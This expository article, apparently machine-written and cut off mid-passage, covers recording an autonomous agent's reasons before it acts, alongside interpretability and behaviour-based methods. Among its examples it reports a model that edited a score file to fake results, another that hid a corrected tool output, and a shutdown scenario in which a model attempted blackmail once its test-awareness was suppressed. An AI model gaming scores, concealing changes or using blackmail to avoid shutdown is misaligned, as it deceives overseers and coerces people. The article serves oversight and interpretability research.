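# Recording the reasons behind an autonomous agent's intended actions

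## What a record of reasons is

A record of reasons is a structured statement that an autonomous agent stores before it acts. It contains the action the agent intends to take, the premises behind that choice, the evidence for each premise, and the links from evidence to premises and from premises to the action. An autonomous agent is any machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one, such as a self-driving car, a delivery planner or a language model that can run commands on a computer. Engineers build these records so that a person or another program can examine the reasons for a decision directly, instead of having to infer them from the agent's later behaviour.

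The idea draws on artificial intelligence, the psychology of planning and the philosophy of action. These fields use words like "reason", "evidence" and "explanation" in different senses, which a small invented example helps to clarify.

### A car that intends to brake

A car is travelling at 12 m/s, about 43 km/h, when its lidar (a sensor that measures distance with pulses of laser light) registers an object 40 m ahead. The car intends to brake at 3 m/s². Its brakes take 0.5 s to respond, and in that time it covers 12 × 0.5 = 6 m. A car that slows at a constant rate *a* from a speed *v* then needs a further *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. The whole stopping distance is

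6 + 12²/(2 × 3) = 6 + 24 = 30 m,

so the car expects to come to rest 10 m short of the object. A record of reasons for this decision might look as follows.

| Entry | Role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at 3 m/s² | Intended action | |
| The car's speed is 12 m/s | Premise | Wheel-speed reading |
| An object stands 40 m ahead | Premise | Lidar return |
| The brakes respond after 0.5 s | Premise | Manufacturer's brake tests |
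| The road is dry, so the tyres can deliver 3 m/s² | Premise (assumption) | None |
| The object will stay where it is | Premise (assumption) | None |
| The car stops after 30 m, 10 m short of the object | Expected outcome | Follows from the five premises |

An intended action is one the agent has chosen but not yet carried out. A premise is a statement the decision relies on, and evidence is the observation, document or tool result that a premise points to. Two of the car's premises have no evidence. They are assumptions, which the car accepts without proof and may withdraw later.

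Support means the premises and links that together warrant a conclusion or an action. Neither the speed nor the distance alone is enough to show that the car will stop in time. All five premises have to hold, so the record needs to link them together to the expected outcome. Anyone who doubts one premise can then see which conclusions and actions depend on it. Truth-maintenance systems, a family of programs dating from the 1970s, track these dependencies automatically.

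Suppose the assumption about the road is wrong, and ice leaves the tyres able to slow the car at only 2 m/s². The braking distance grows from 24 to 36 m, the total becomes 42 m, and the car hits the object at nearly 3 m/s. The weakest braking that still stops the car within 40 m is 12²/(2 × 34), or about 2.1 m/s². A reader can work out that threshold from a record that contains the calculation, but not from an entry that reads only "safe to brake".

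A defeater is information that contradicts a conclusion or breaks the link between the conclusion and its evidence. A warning of ice from another car would be a defeater because it contradicts the premise that the road is dry. If a self-test found the lidar's window fogged over, there might well be an object 40 m ahead, but the lidar return would no longer give the car good reason to believe so.

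The choice to brake is also an anticipatory decision, meaning that it rests on predictions of what will happen if the agent acts or does not. If the car keeps its present speed, it will reach the object in 40/12 ≈ 3.3 s. A thermostat that turns on the heating at 18 °C also makes a decision in a limited sense, but it predicts nothing, so a record of its reasons would contain no expected outcome to compare with the result.

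### Event logs, later explanations and chains of thought

Many machines already keep an event log, a time-stamped list of what happened. Leilani Gilpin, who worked on self-explaining vehicles as a doctoral student at MIT, described a car's log in a talk soon after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Her *Self-Explanation and Self-Driving* used simulated data in the format of the Controller Area Network, which a car's microcontrollers use to exchange messages. Each line holds a time, a code for a component and a few numbers, such as the rotation speeds of the left and right front wheels. The codes vary by make and model and are not public, so they have to be reverse-engineered. Her simulation could use ten of them.

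A log of this kind would show the car in the braking scene engaging its brakes at 0.5 s and its wheels at rest at 4.5 s, and it would show the same if the car had braked for a shadow.

Gilpin's group turned such logs into post-hoc explanations, which are composed after the decision. Their program picked out the intervals in which something notable happened and checked them against constraints on reasonable driving (a driver should probably not press the accelerator in a sharp right turn). It also tracked which inferences depended on which, to build an account of what happened and why. Such an explanation can be quite accurate about a skid or a loss of tyre pressure, because these physical events leave traces in the log. It is less reliable about the premises the car acted on, since many different premises would have led to the same braking, and whoever composes the explanation already knows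 the outcome.

A chain of thought, the text a language model writes as it reasons, comes before the answer or action and may well mention every premise in the table above. But it is free text, so nothing marks which sentences are assumptions, no field links "40 m" to the lidar return, and the model can drop an early premise partway through without any indication in the text. A structured record removes these difficulties for whoever has to check it.

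An agent can settle on an action and then, before acting, write down respectable reasons that did not lead to the decision. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision, and neither an early timestamp nor a tidy format guarantees it. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, addresses the same question but has its own limits.

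### From anticipatory thinking to machines that explain

The forward-looking part of the idea comes from research on people. The psychologist Gary Klein and the consultant David Snowden described anticipatory thinking as imagining how unexpected events could upset a plan. People do it when they suspect their margin for error has become too small. Unlike diagnosis, which traces an event back to its cause, anticipatory thinking starts from the present situation and considers events that have not happened and may never happen. According to an account on the site of The Cynefin Company, Snowden's firm, the related phrase "anticipatory awareness" came from a project with Klein in Singapore.

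AI researchers took up anticipatory thinking at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Arlington, Virginia, in November 2019. Adam Amos-Binks, Dustin Dannenhauer and colleagues published the papers in *Short Paper Proceedings of the Workshop on Cognitive Systems for Anticipatory Thinking* (2020). One of them, Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer's *Anticipatory Thinking* (2019), connected the psychology of anticipatory thinking to goal-reasoning agents, programs that form and revise their own goals as their surroundings change.

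In a report on the meeting, Amos-Binks defined anticipatory thinking as the deliberate and divergent consideration of relevant possible futures. "Divergent" distinguishes it from forecasting, where the goal is a single correct answer. A forecast for the braking car is one number, 30 m. An agent that uses anticipatory thinking also considers what follows if the road is icy or the object starts to move, and acts knowing that any of these may turn out to be true. Amos-Binks sorted the methods presented into tools that prompt people to think ahead and programs that do the anticipatory thinking themselves. He judged the programs a better fit for autonomous systems that have a representation of their environment. He also conceded that the field had not yet defined success at anticipatory thinking, let alone measured it.

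Gilpin's *Explaining Possible Futures for Robust Autonomous Decision-Making* (2019) is the paper that comes closest to a record of reasons. It proposes that an autonomous system explain the possible futures that inform its present decision. Gilpin's slides, *Explanation-based Anomaly Detection*, describe the architecture, which puts a monitor around each subsystem of a car and adds a synthesizer that reconciles their outputs.

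Gilpin's doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (2020), defines a justification as a description of whether something is right or reasonable. An explanation is a justification that also describes the causes, context or consequences of an error, a failure or a stable state of the system, and it answers "why" questions. In the braking scene, "braking is reasonable, because the car needs 30 m and has 40" is a justification. It becomes an explanation once it includes the lidar return that prompted the braking and the collision that would follow without braking. A record of reasons contains the information needed for both.

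The thesis also describes how a machine might choose between premises when it cannot rule any of them out. Suppose the perception system reports something odd on the road, such as a lawnmower. Either the lawnmower is there or the perception system has a fault. Gilpin would have the machine simulate the consequences of acting on each premise and look for the choice whose results are least bad across the possibilities. The braking car can run the same comparison. If it brakes and the object is real, it stops with 10 m to spare. If it brakes for a false detection, it has stopped unnecessarily and may have alarmed the driver behind. If it carries on, no harm follows from a false detection, but it hits a real object at 12 m/s. Unless another vehicle is following very closely, braking is the better choice, and the car doesn't have to determine whether the object exists. A record that read only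 "object ahead, therefore brake" would misstate that reasoning by implying that the decision depended on certainty about the object.

No machine can simulate everything, and Gilpin excludes events such as a meteor strike when there is no sign of an incoming meteor. But elsewhere in the thesis, she wants a car to imagine a pedestrian hidden behind a large truck, whom no sensor has reported. The two passages are consistent only if evidence includes general knowledge, such as the fact that trucks block the view and people cross the road behind them. The designer of a record therefore has to decide whether a premise may cite background knowledge as well as sensor readings.

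Slides from the study of human analysts, posted on the National Academies website, include listing all assumptions among misguided ways to improve anticipatory thinking, along with using AI to build smarter machines. This warning about foresight seems right, because a list contains only the assumptions that somebody thought of. The car's record will not include "no child is behind the truck" unless something in the car's design raises the possibility. A record of reasons has the more modest purpose of showing the premises a decision did use, so that others can look for a missing one.

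### Who reads the record, and for what

Some readers want to check a decision before it takes effect. In the braking scene they have half a second, which is too short for a person, so another program has to do the check. It can redo the sum, confirm that 30 is less than 40, and compare the assumption of a dry road with the outside temperature. When the agent is a language model about to delete files or pay an invoice, a person may have time to read the record and refuse. Gilpin regards the machine as the main audience for its own explanations, which its subsystems use to challenge one another, and says the system should correct or disable any part whose explanation is inadequate.

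Other readers want to understand the decision, at the time or afterwards. MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes a recent method from MIT and the vehicle company Motional that explains a driving model's decisions clearly enough for people to anticipate its errors. People usually reach this kind of understanding by repeatedly asking "why", and Gilpin, drawing on the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, suggests that an answer is complete when nobody can keep asking. For example, a car is going to brake because an object is 40 m ahead, and the evidence for the object is a returned lidar pulse. Soon after that, the record contains no further reasons. People reach a similar limit. Someone who smells smoke cannot justify the smell, but can still explain why they told everyone to leave the building. How many levels of reasons a record should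 include depends on who will be asking.

Others use the record to assign responsibility. After the Uber crash, Gilpin noted, commentators blamed the safety driver or the pedestrian, while her group wanted to know whether some part of the car had failed, and the data that could settle the matter was not available. A record of reasons would have narrowed the argument, though the philosophy of action suggests a limit on how far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* quotes Jonathan Dancy's view that "motivating" and "normative" reasons answer two questions, what moved the agent to act and whether that consideration favoured the action, rather than being two sorts of reason.

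The same entries can also serve first as an argument and later as part of an explanation. *8 Reasons Why Arguments and Explanations are Different* recounts that philosophers commonly distinguish arguments, whose premises are meant to justify a conclusion, from explanations. Until the car brakes, its record serves as an argument for braking. Afterwards nobody disputes that the car braked, and the record becomes part of an explanation. The chapter also reports Dufour's objection that it is unclear who decides when a claim is certain enough to explain rather than argue for. The objection has force in a courtroom, where one side may treat the object on the road as an established fact while the other denies it was there.

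Suppose the road was icy and the car hit the object. The record shows that the car assumed a dry road without evidence. If the record is faithful, that answers Dancy's question about motivation. Whether a car should assume a dry road on a freezing morning is a matter for traffic law and engineering standards, and the fault may lie with the engineers who let it drive with no measurement of grip.

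## Choosing between recorded reasons, model internals and observed behaviour

Only a faithful record can show investigators why the car acted as it did in the collision on the icy road. Investigators who doubt the record can examine the computations inside the car's software, or study many hours of its driving to work out which aims fit its behaviour, but each method answers a different question.

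| Route | Question it answers | What it needs | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded reasons | Which premises and evidence support the action? | An agent that writes them down before acting | The reasons played no part in the decision, or a premise is missing |
| Model internals | Which computations produced the output? | Access to the model's weights and activations, and a way to alter them | The investigator misreads a signal, or the method misses the one that mattered |
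| Observed behaviour | Which aim best fits what the agent does? | Many observations of similar situations and a list of possible aims | The real aim is not on the list, or several aims fit equally well |

The methods also differ in who can use them. Customers of a commercial language model can usually ask it to record its reasons but can't see its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Observing behaviour takes the longest, but an outsider can do it without the manufacturer's help, even if the agent keeps no record.

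Gilpin, Bau and colleagues sorted explanations of neural networks in a similar way in *Explaining Explanations* (2018). Some explain a network's processing (why this input led to that output) and others its representations (what information the network contains). A third category covers systems designed to produce their own explanations, and a record of reasons belongs there. Gilpin and colleagues judged an explanation by whether people can understand it and whether it accurately describes how the system works, and they noted that it is hard to achieve both at once.

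### Causes and reasons

Suppose engineers find a signal in the braking car's software that rises just before the car brakes. They switch the signal off, put the same object in front of the car, and the car drives on, which shows that the signal is a cause of the braking. They still don't know whether it stands for "object ahead" or "dark patch on the road", or whether braking was sensible. A good reason is a consideration that favours the action, such as the fact that an object is 40 m away. People can check such a claim against the world, but they can check a number inside a network this way only after working out what it represents.

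The assumption that the road is dry appears in the record but not in the car's internals. Suppose the car's program contains the braking rate of 3 m/s² as a constant. An engineer who traces the computation will find the constant and can show that changing it changes the stopping distance. But the engineer will find nothing about ice, because no part of the program represents the state of the road. The record contains the premise "the road is dry" because its designers attached that condition to the constant. The premise's evidence field is empty, and anyone who measures a temperature below freezing can challenge the premise.

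Model internals can show how a model does arithmetic when its stated reasons do not. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache recall earlier research in which a language model's account of how it added numbers had little to do with how it had reached the result. If such a model recorded the braking calculation, a checker could confirm that 6 + 24 = 30, and the record would support the action. But it would mislead anyone who used it to predict when the model will get a sum wrong.

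### Finding words inside a language model

Interpretability methods have traditionally produced signals that researchers must then label. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published a method whose output is already a list of words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they looked for internal states that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

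A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, the activation, and a stack of layers updates this list one after another. After the last layer, a fixed matrix *W* turns the activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token. Activations in the middle layers have no ready-made translation into words, so Gurnee and colleagues built an approximate one, which they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it shows how much each number in the final activation would change if a number in a middle layer changed slightly. For each layer ℓ they computed

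*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*),

where *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the activation at layer ℓ and token *t*, and *t*′ is the same token or any later one. The average covers all such pairs of tokens in a thousand prompts that resemble the model's training text. Multiplying an activation by *J*(ℓ), normalising the result and applying *W* gives a ranked list of the words that the activation disposes the model to say. The averaging matters because a single prompt would mix the general disposition to say "spider" with whatever use the model was making of spiders in that prompt.

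Each token in the vocabulary now has its own direction in the space of activations. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of points that can be formed by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the model's activations.

The researchers then gave the model the incomplete sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. This alone doesn't show that "spider" helped cause the answer, because the word could be present without affecting it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Similarly, an agent can write a record of reasons alongside a decision that it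 reaches some other way.

To find out, the researchers edited the activation. They measured how much of it lay along the "spider" direction and how much along the "ant" direction, exchanged the two amounts and left everything else alone. If *V* contains the two directions and *c* the two amounts, the new activation is

*h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*),

where σ swaps the two entries of *c*. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

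Over 50 questions of this type, replacing the intermediate word with a random one from the same category made the answer matching the new word the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier in the sequence of layers than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model uses the intermediate word before it has computed the answer, and that the swap doesn't work simply because the "spider" direction includes a little of "8". The evidence on this point is less clear for the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B, on which Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims. In his commentary he reports that the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

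Gurnee and colleagues also represented the intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space carried roughly 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

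Some computations bypass the J-space. The researchers asked the model to continue a passage whose lines were roughly equal in length. It broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length, but the lens showed no numbers. An edit that replaced any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line break. When they asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same edit changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model used the length in both tasks, but the length was in the J-space only when the model had to report it. When the model had to give only the first letter of the number, the edit changed "F" to "S".

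### How close the words come to reasons

The Jacobian lens helps connect a model's internals to its reasons because its output names concepts that a person can recognise, and editing those concepts can change what the model does. It can also reveal considerations that an agent would be unlikely to record. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. While it typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". In another audit, the model replaced a tool's incorrect output with the correct value and did not disclose the change. The lens showed "secret" just after the wrong output appeared. A record that cited the tool as evidence for the corrected value would have been false, but a reader could have found the discrepancy without access to the model's internals by comparing the record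 with the tool's log.

A list of words lacks most of what makes a record useful. Gurnee and colleagues describe their readout as a bag of concepts and acknowledge that it does not show how the concepts fit together. Suppose the lens showed "ice", "road" and "brake" in a model driving a car. The list would look much the same whether the model was treating the road as icy or had ruled ice out, and it would not link "ice" to evidence such as a thermometer reading. The record's entry "the road is dry (assumption, no evidence)" removes the ambiguity.

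The lens also covers only concepts that have a single-token name. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as two separate words, and more abstract ideas may not appear at all. The researchers cannot make sense of some readouts, and they do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch misbehaviour. A model could carry out a well-practised bad habit without using the J-space, as it does when it breaks lines. Nanda distinguishes finding the variables a model stores from finding the algorithm that computes them, and says the lens does the first. He expects it to miss important things and raise false alarms, and would use it mainly to suggest hypotheses.

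In one of the paper's experiments, removing the most active J-space content reduced the model's performance on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The researchers interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold internally. Written steps can therefore be part of the computation, at least when a problem is too hard to solve in one go. But an agent that chooses an easy action and then fills in a form doesn't need the form to make its choice. Researchers can test whether the stated reasons contributed to an action by changing them and observing whether the action changes.

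### Inferring aims from behaviour

Someone with neither a record of a vehicle's reasons nor access to its software can still observe how it drives. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) infers a vehicle's aims from 830 scenes in nuScenes, a dataset of urban driving. Each scene lasts about twenty seconds, with two frames per second.

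The method starts by reducing every frame to eleven features, such as the vehicle's speed band, its position in the lane and whether a pedestrian is in front of it. Each combination of features is a state. The researchers label what the vehicle does next as an action, for example "Brake" or "GasTurnRight" (accelerating while turning right). They then draw a graph in which arrows connect the states. Each arrow carries the probability, estimated from the data, that a vehicle in state *s* takes action *a* and ends up in state *s*′:

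*P*(*s*′, *a* | *s*) = *P*(*a* | *s*) × *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*).

The researchers specify the possible aims, which Montese and colleagues call desires. A desire *d* consists of a set of states *S*_d and a set of actions *A*_d that fulfil the desire in those states. For the desire to let a pedestrian cross, *S*_d contains the states with a crosswalk and a pedestrian ahead, and *A*_d contains braking and stopping. The intention value *I*_d(*s*) is the probability that a vehicle starting in state *s* will reach a state in *S*_d and take an action in *A*_d there. The method computes this value by adding up the probabilities of all the paths through the graph that end this way.

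Suppose a vehicle will meet a pedestrian at a crosswalk in the next state with probability 0.8, whatever it does now. In that next state it brakes with probability 0.9, and there is no later opportunity to give way. Then

*I*_d(*s*) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Montese and colleagues attribute an intention to the vehicle when the value reaches 0.5. At that threshold, they could attribute at least one desire 75.7% of the time, and the vehicle then had a 92.0% probability of fulfilling it. So the method accounts for most ordinary driving, though much of that driving is lane keeping.

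It worked less well in a less ordinary scene. A vehicle joins a main road and starts moving left into another lane. A second car cuts in from the far left without signalling, and the first vehicle brakes almost to a halt. At state 14, before the trouble, the intention value for keeping to the lane is 0.993. At state 20, the vehicle is moving slowly on a lane divider with objects ahead. The value for lane keeping has dropped below 0.5, and the leading intention is a lane change to the *right*, at 0.589. According to the graph, the vehicle could best fulfil this intention by accelerating while turning right, which would raise the value by 0.411 to 1.0, but it brakes instead.

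The researchers then looked for a desire that braking would serve. The best candidate was a lane change to the left, but braking had only a 0.2 probability of raising the intention value by 0.008, which explains almost nothing. Montese and colleagues suggest that the vehicle was probably pursuing a desire missing from their list, such as avoiding an obstacle. This seems very likely, since a car was cutting in ahead, but the method could only return desires that were on the list. The researchers also found that the map omits part of a lane divider, so the intention to change lanes to the left appears later in the analysis than the manoeuvre does in the scene.

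A record written at state 20 could have contained the intention to brake, the premise that another car was entering the lane, the sensor reading supporting that premise, and the expectation that the vehicle would stop in time. It could also have shown whether the vehicle had abandoned the left lane change or only postponed it. The vehicle completed the change once the road was clear, so the value of 0.589 for moving right may reflect little more than what the vehicle did in other scenes that passed through the same state. The nuScenes map also doesn't include the colour of traffic lights, so Montese and colleagues treat every light as red. They find that the vehicle fails to brake or stop in 16.4% of the cases where they attribute an intention to do so, but most of those lights were probably green. Recording the colour as a premise would make it possible to distinguish those cases from violations.

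In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) points out another weakness of the intention value, which is that it mixes what the agent chooses with what its surroundings make possible. In the crosswalk example, 0.8 comes from the surroundings and 0.9 from the vehicle. A less considerate vehicle on a busier street, with the two numbers reversed, would also score 0.72. Montese proposes comparing the value with a "potential intention", the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action with the desire in mind. This is 0.8 for the considerate vehicle and 0.9 for the less considerate one, so the less considerate one falls further short of its potential.

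Behaviour can nevertheless reveal a pattern that is hard to see in individual records. The same analysis attributes an intention to ignore a stop sign 3.2% of the time, and the vehicle fulfils it in 90.2% of those cases. If each of those drives had come with a record stating that the junction was clear, any one record might have satisfied a reader. But all the records and the graph together would suggest that the vehicle does not treat a stop sign as a reason to stop.

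### Whether beliefs and aims are enough

Recorded reasons, model internals and observed behaviour can each provide an explanation such as "the car braked because it detected an object and aimed not to hit it". Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of explanation is enough to judge a machine's decision.

The philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics hold machines to a standard that people could not meet. When a judge or a doctor has to justify a decision, we ask what they believed and what they were trying to achieve, not what their neurons were doing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. We treat something as having beliefs and aims, and expect it to act sensibly given those beliefs and aims. Since people justify actions to one another in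 these terms, Zerilli and his co-authors conclude that algorithmic decisions should be justified in the same way. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022), Zerilli defends explanations that people can understand, even though he accepts that they may leave out how a network computes its output.

Evidence about human introspection supports his argument. Dehaene and Naccache point to well-documented situations in which people invent explanations of their own mental processes. In studies of choice blindness, experimenters secretly replace the option a person has chosen, and many people then give reasons for a choice they never made. If such failures don't disqualify human testimony altogether, similar failures arguably shouldn't disqualify a machine's.

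The opposing view is that an account of beliefs and aims is only a story that fits the behaviour until somebody shows that it matches the computation behind it. We have some independent grounds for trusting people's accounts, including long experience of how humans tend to reason. A language model can produce a fluent justification for almost anything, so fluency is weak evidence of what drove its decision.

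An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues gives this view some support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that the same executive plans to shut it down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The researchers then suppressed the J-space directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of runs in which the model said in its reasoning that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). Its suspicion of a test had therefore contributed to its good behaviour. It still refused in most of the altered runs and gave ethical grounds, so an observer who attributed the original refusals only to ethics would have been partly right.

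But the missing factor is itself a belief, namely that the situation was a test. The experiment shows that researchers may need access to the computation to find out which beliefs mattered, but not that the final explanation has to describe matrices and activations. Zerilli's opponents therefore have a stronger case about the evidence an explanation requires than about the form it should take.

How much of that evidence is necessary depends on the decision. The model's ethical reasons may be enough to judge one refusal to blackmail. A company deciding whether to connect the model to real email accounts needs to know whether the model would still refuse if it believed the situation was real. The model's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in most runs, but only the intervention showed that this suspicion affected its behaviour. The braking car is easier to check if its engineers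 make the program calculate the stopping distance directly from the recorded premises. They can then change the recorded distance from 40 m to 400 m and see whether the car still brakes.

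## Deciding what to record before the action

The designer has to choose the record's fields before the agent starts work, because nobody can recover a reason that the agent never stored. For example, engineers can change a recorded distance from 40 m to 400 m only if the record contains a distance. Nine fields cover most questions about a decision: the goal, the intended action, the options considered, the premises, the evidence for each premise, the general rule that makes the evidence relevant, the expected outcome, the reason for rejecting each alternative, and the conditions under which the agent should reconsider.

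Several of these fields come from research on explainable agency. *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) uses this term for an autonomous agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. In the paper's example, a robot plans and carries out a military mission, then answers a supervisor's questions at a debriefing. It has to explain the decisions it made while planning, including which alternatives it considered, why it chose one and what it expected from each. It also has to report what it did, explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted, and put all of this in terms people find familiar.

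The robot is debriefed after the mission, but its answers depend on an episodic memory, where it stores the states, actions and values it considers during the mission. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, rules out plausible accounts composed afterwards and concludes that opaque policies learned from large training sets are not enough. By that standard, even a language-model agent that fills in all nine fields must be tested separately to see whether the recorded reasons produced the action.

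### Goal, action and options

If the record omits the goal, a reader has to guess why the car braked. It might have been avoiding an object, letting someone cross, or slowing for a turn, and it should release the brakes at a different moment in each case.

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent's beliefs are the information it holds, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, want reports on accidents and near misses to explain an agent's choices by the information it had and what it was trying to achieve, both of which a BDI agent already stores.

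Explicit beliefs also make a limited kind of proof possible. Engineers would like to prove □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, but this requires a model of the whole outside world. Dennis and colleagues instead prove □**B**¬bad, where **B** stands for "the agent believes". The agent then never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. The car on the icy road could satisfy this property and still hit the object, because it believed the road was dry. Dennis and colleagues offer guarantees only for an agent's decisions, not for the effects of those decisions in the world.

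The record needs to describe the intended action in enough detail for someone to compare it with what the agent then does. "Brake" is too vague, for example, because it fits both a gentle stop and an emergency stop. Storing only the general plan behind the action isn't enough either. *AgentSpeaX*, by Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, covers agents that run the same plan many times, such as a robot that repeatedly picks up rubbish. Its method attaches a time to each goal, belief and preference, so that a question about the third piece of rubbish doesn't produce the reasons for picking up the first.

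A list of options shows what the agent compared. A small example comes from Rao and Georgeff (2013), in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, a paper from 1991. Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives, can stand for the House again, stand for the Senate or retire. He is certain to keep his House seat, which he values at 200. A Senate seat is worth 300 to him and a lost Senate race 100. If *p* is his chance of winning the race, standing for the Senate is worth

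300*p* + 100(1 − *p*),

which exceeds 200 when *p* is above 0.5. Phil believes that he could retire but has no goal of doing so, so he never assigns retirement a value. A record that listed only the winning option would hide the difference between the House, which Phil weighed and might return to if a poll went badly, and retirement, which he never weighed at all.

Earlier commitments also remove options. Rao and Georgeff describe intentions as plans the agent is committed to, which rule out conflicting options so that the agent doesn't have to reconsider everything at each step. Suppose the braking car never considered the left lane because it had already committed to turning right at the next junction. Its record should cite that commitment, or a reader may think the car checked the left lane and found it occupied.

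### Premises and their evidence

When an agent labels each premise by kind, a reader knows how to check it. An observation, such as a lidar return, can be wrong because the sensor is faulty. A rule, such as the braking rate that tyres can deliver on a dry road, may not cover the present case. A default assumption, such as that the road is dry, holds until there is a sign to the contrary, such as a freezing temperature. A permission lasts until whoever granted it withdraws it. A prediction, such as that an object will stay where it is, can only be checked against what happens later. Some premises are of two kinds, since an agent may accept a prediction by default.

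Permissions are easy to overlook because they don't describe the physical situation. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) describes an agent that is about to refund a customer. The agent relies on five premises: the order arrived, the item has a defect, nobody has issued a refund yet, the amount of 80 is within the current limit of 100, and the agent has the authority to issue refunds. If the record left out the last premise and a manager then withdrew the agent's authority, the other four would still seem to justify the payment.

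The record of a permission also needs an evidence field that identifies who granted it, because the source can determine whether the permission still holds. In *NAQD Env* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models withdraw the right actions when circumstances change, a sub-agent loses its permission when its parent agent does. A co-agent whose permission came directly from the person in charge keeps it. If both entries read only "authorised", a reader couldn't tell which permission had ended.

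An agent may also have good reason to break a rule. Langley imagines a driver who runs red lights and drives on the pavement to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. If a machine did this, its record would have to include the traffic laws it broke and the aim that took priority over them, which was to save a life. Langley hypothesizes that an agent that can explain its decisions and follow social norms needs no further machinery to justify itself in this way. This hypothesis still needs testing.

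The evidence field separates what the agent observed from what it assumed. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of language-model agents for office tasks, assigns this job to the harness, the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools. The harness stores each decision with its goal, the constraints that applied and references to the evidence. When an agent recomputes a growth rate for a report, the record shows which two figures it compared and why it considered them comparable. The reason is a general rule about the figures that neither of them contains.

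### The rule that makes the evidence relevant

Early medical programs showed that without the general rule, a program can report its steps but not the reason for them. The Digitalis Therapy Advisor, built at MIT in the 1970s, recommended doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat but is poisonous in excess. If the patient's blood calcium was above 10, the program multiplied the dose by 0.75. It kept a trace of every step it carried out. When a doctor asked why it needed the calcium level, it replied that it was checking the sensitivity due to calcium, as part of checking sensitivities, which was a step in beginning therapy.

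The answer is accurate but gives no medical reason. High calcium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. Digitalis has the same effect, so a patient with high calcium needs less of it. The programmers relied on this fact when they wrote the rule, but the program could run without it. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. Even a detailed trace contains only the steps the program followed, not the reasons for them.

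Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a program that wrote the dosing program and recorded how it had derived it. XPLAIN started from the goal "administer digitalis" and broke it down into smaller steps, using two stores of knowledge. The domain model held causal facts, for example that high calcium and low potassium can each lead to fibrillation. The domain principles were general strategies. One was to reduce the dose if the patient has a finding that causes a dangerous condition which an overdose of the drug also causes. XPLAIN searched the domain model for such findings, identified high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a rule for each.

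When a doctor asked why the new program had asked for the potassium level, it explained that low potassium and digitalis both disturb the heart's pacing, so it would reduce the dose if potassium was low. When the program then asked for the calcium level, it gave a shorter explanation that noted the similarity to potassium.

XPLAIN's justifications could be no better than its domain model, and the sample dialogue gives no reason for the size of the reduction. The braking car's record has the same gap if it includes the rule "on a dry road the tyres can deliver 8 m/s²" but doesn't cite the tests behind the number. The engineers can store the rule and its justification once, and each record can cite the version that was in force.

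Fox and Krause (2013), in *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems*, another paper from 1991, build the general rule into the form of every argument. Classical decision theory multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value and picks the option with the highest total. Fox and Krause object that this covers only the last part of a decision. Somebody has already recognised that there is a decision to make, found the options and worked out which knowledge is relevant. Their alternative represents an argument as a triple,

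(*P*, *S*, *G*),

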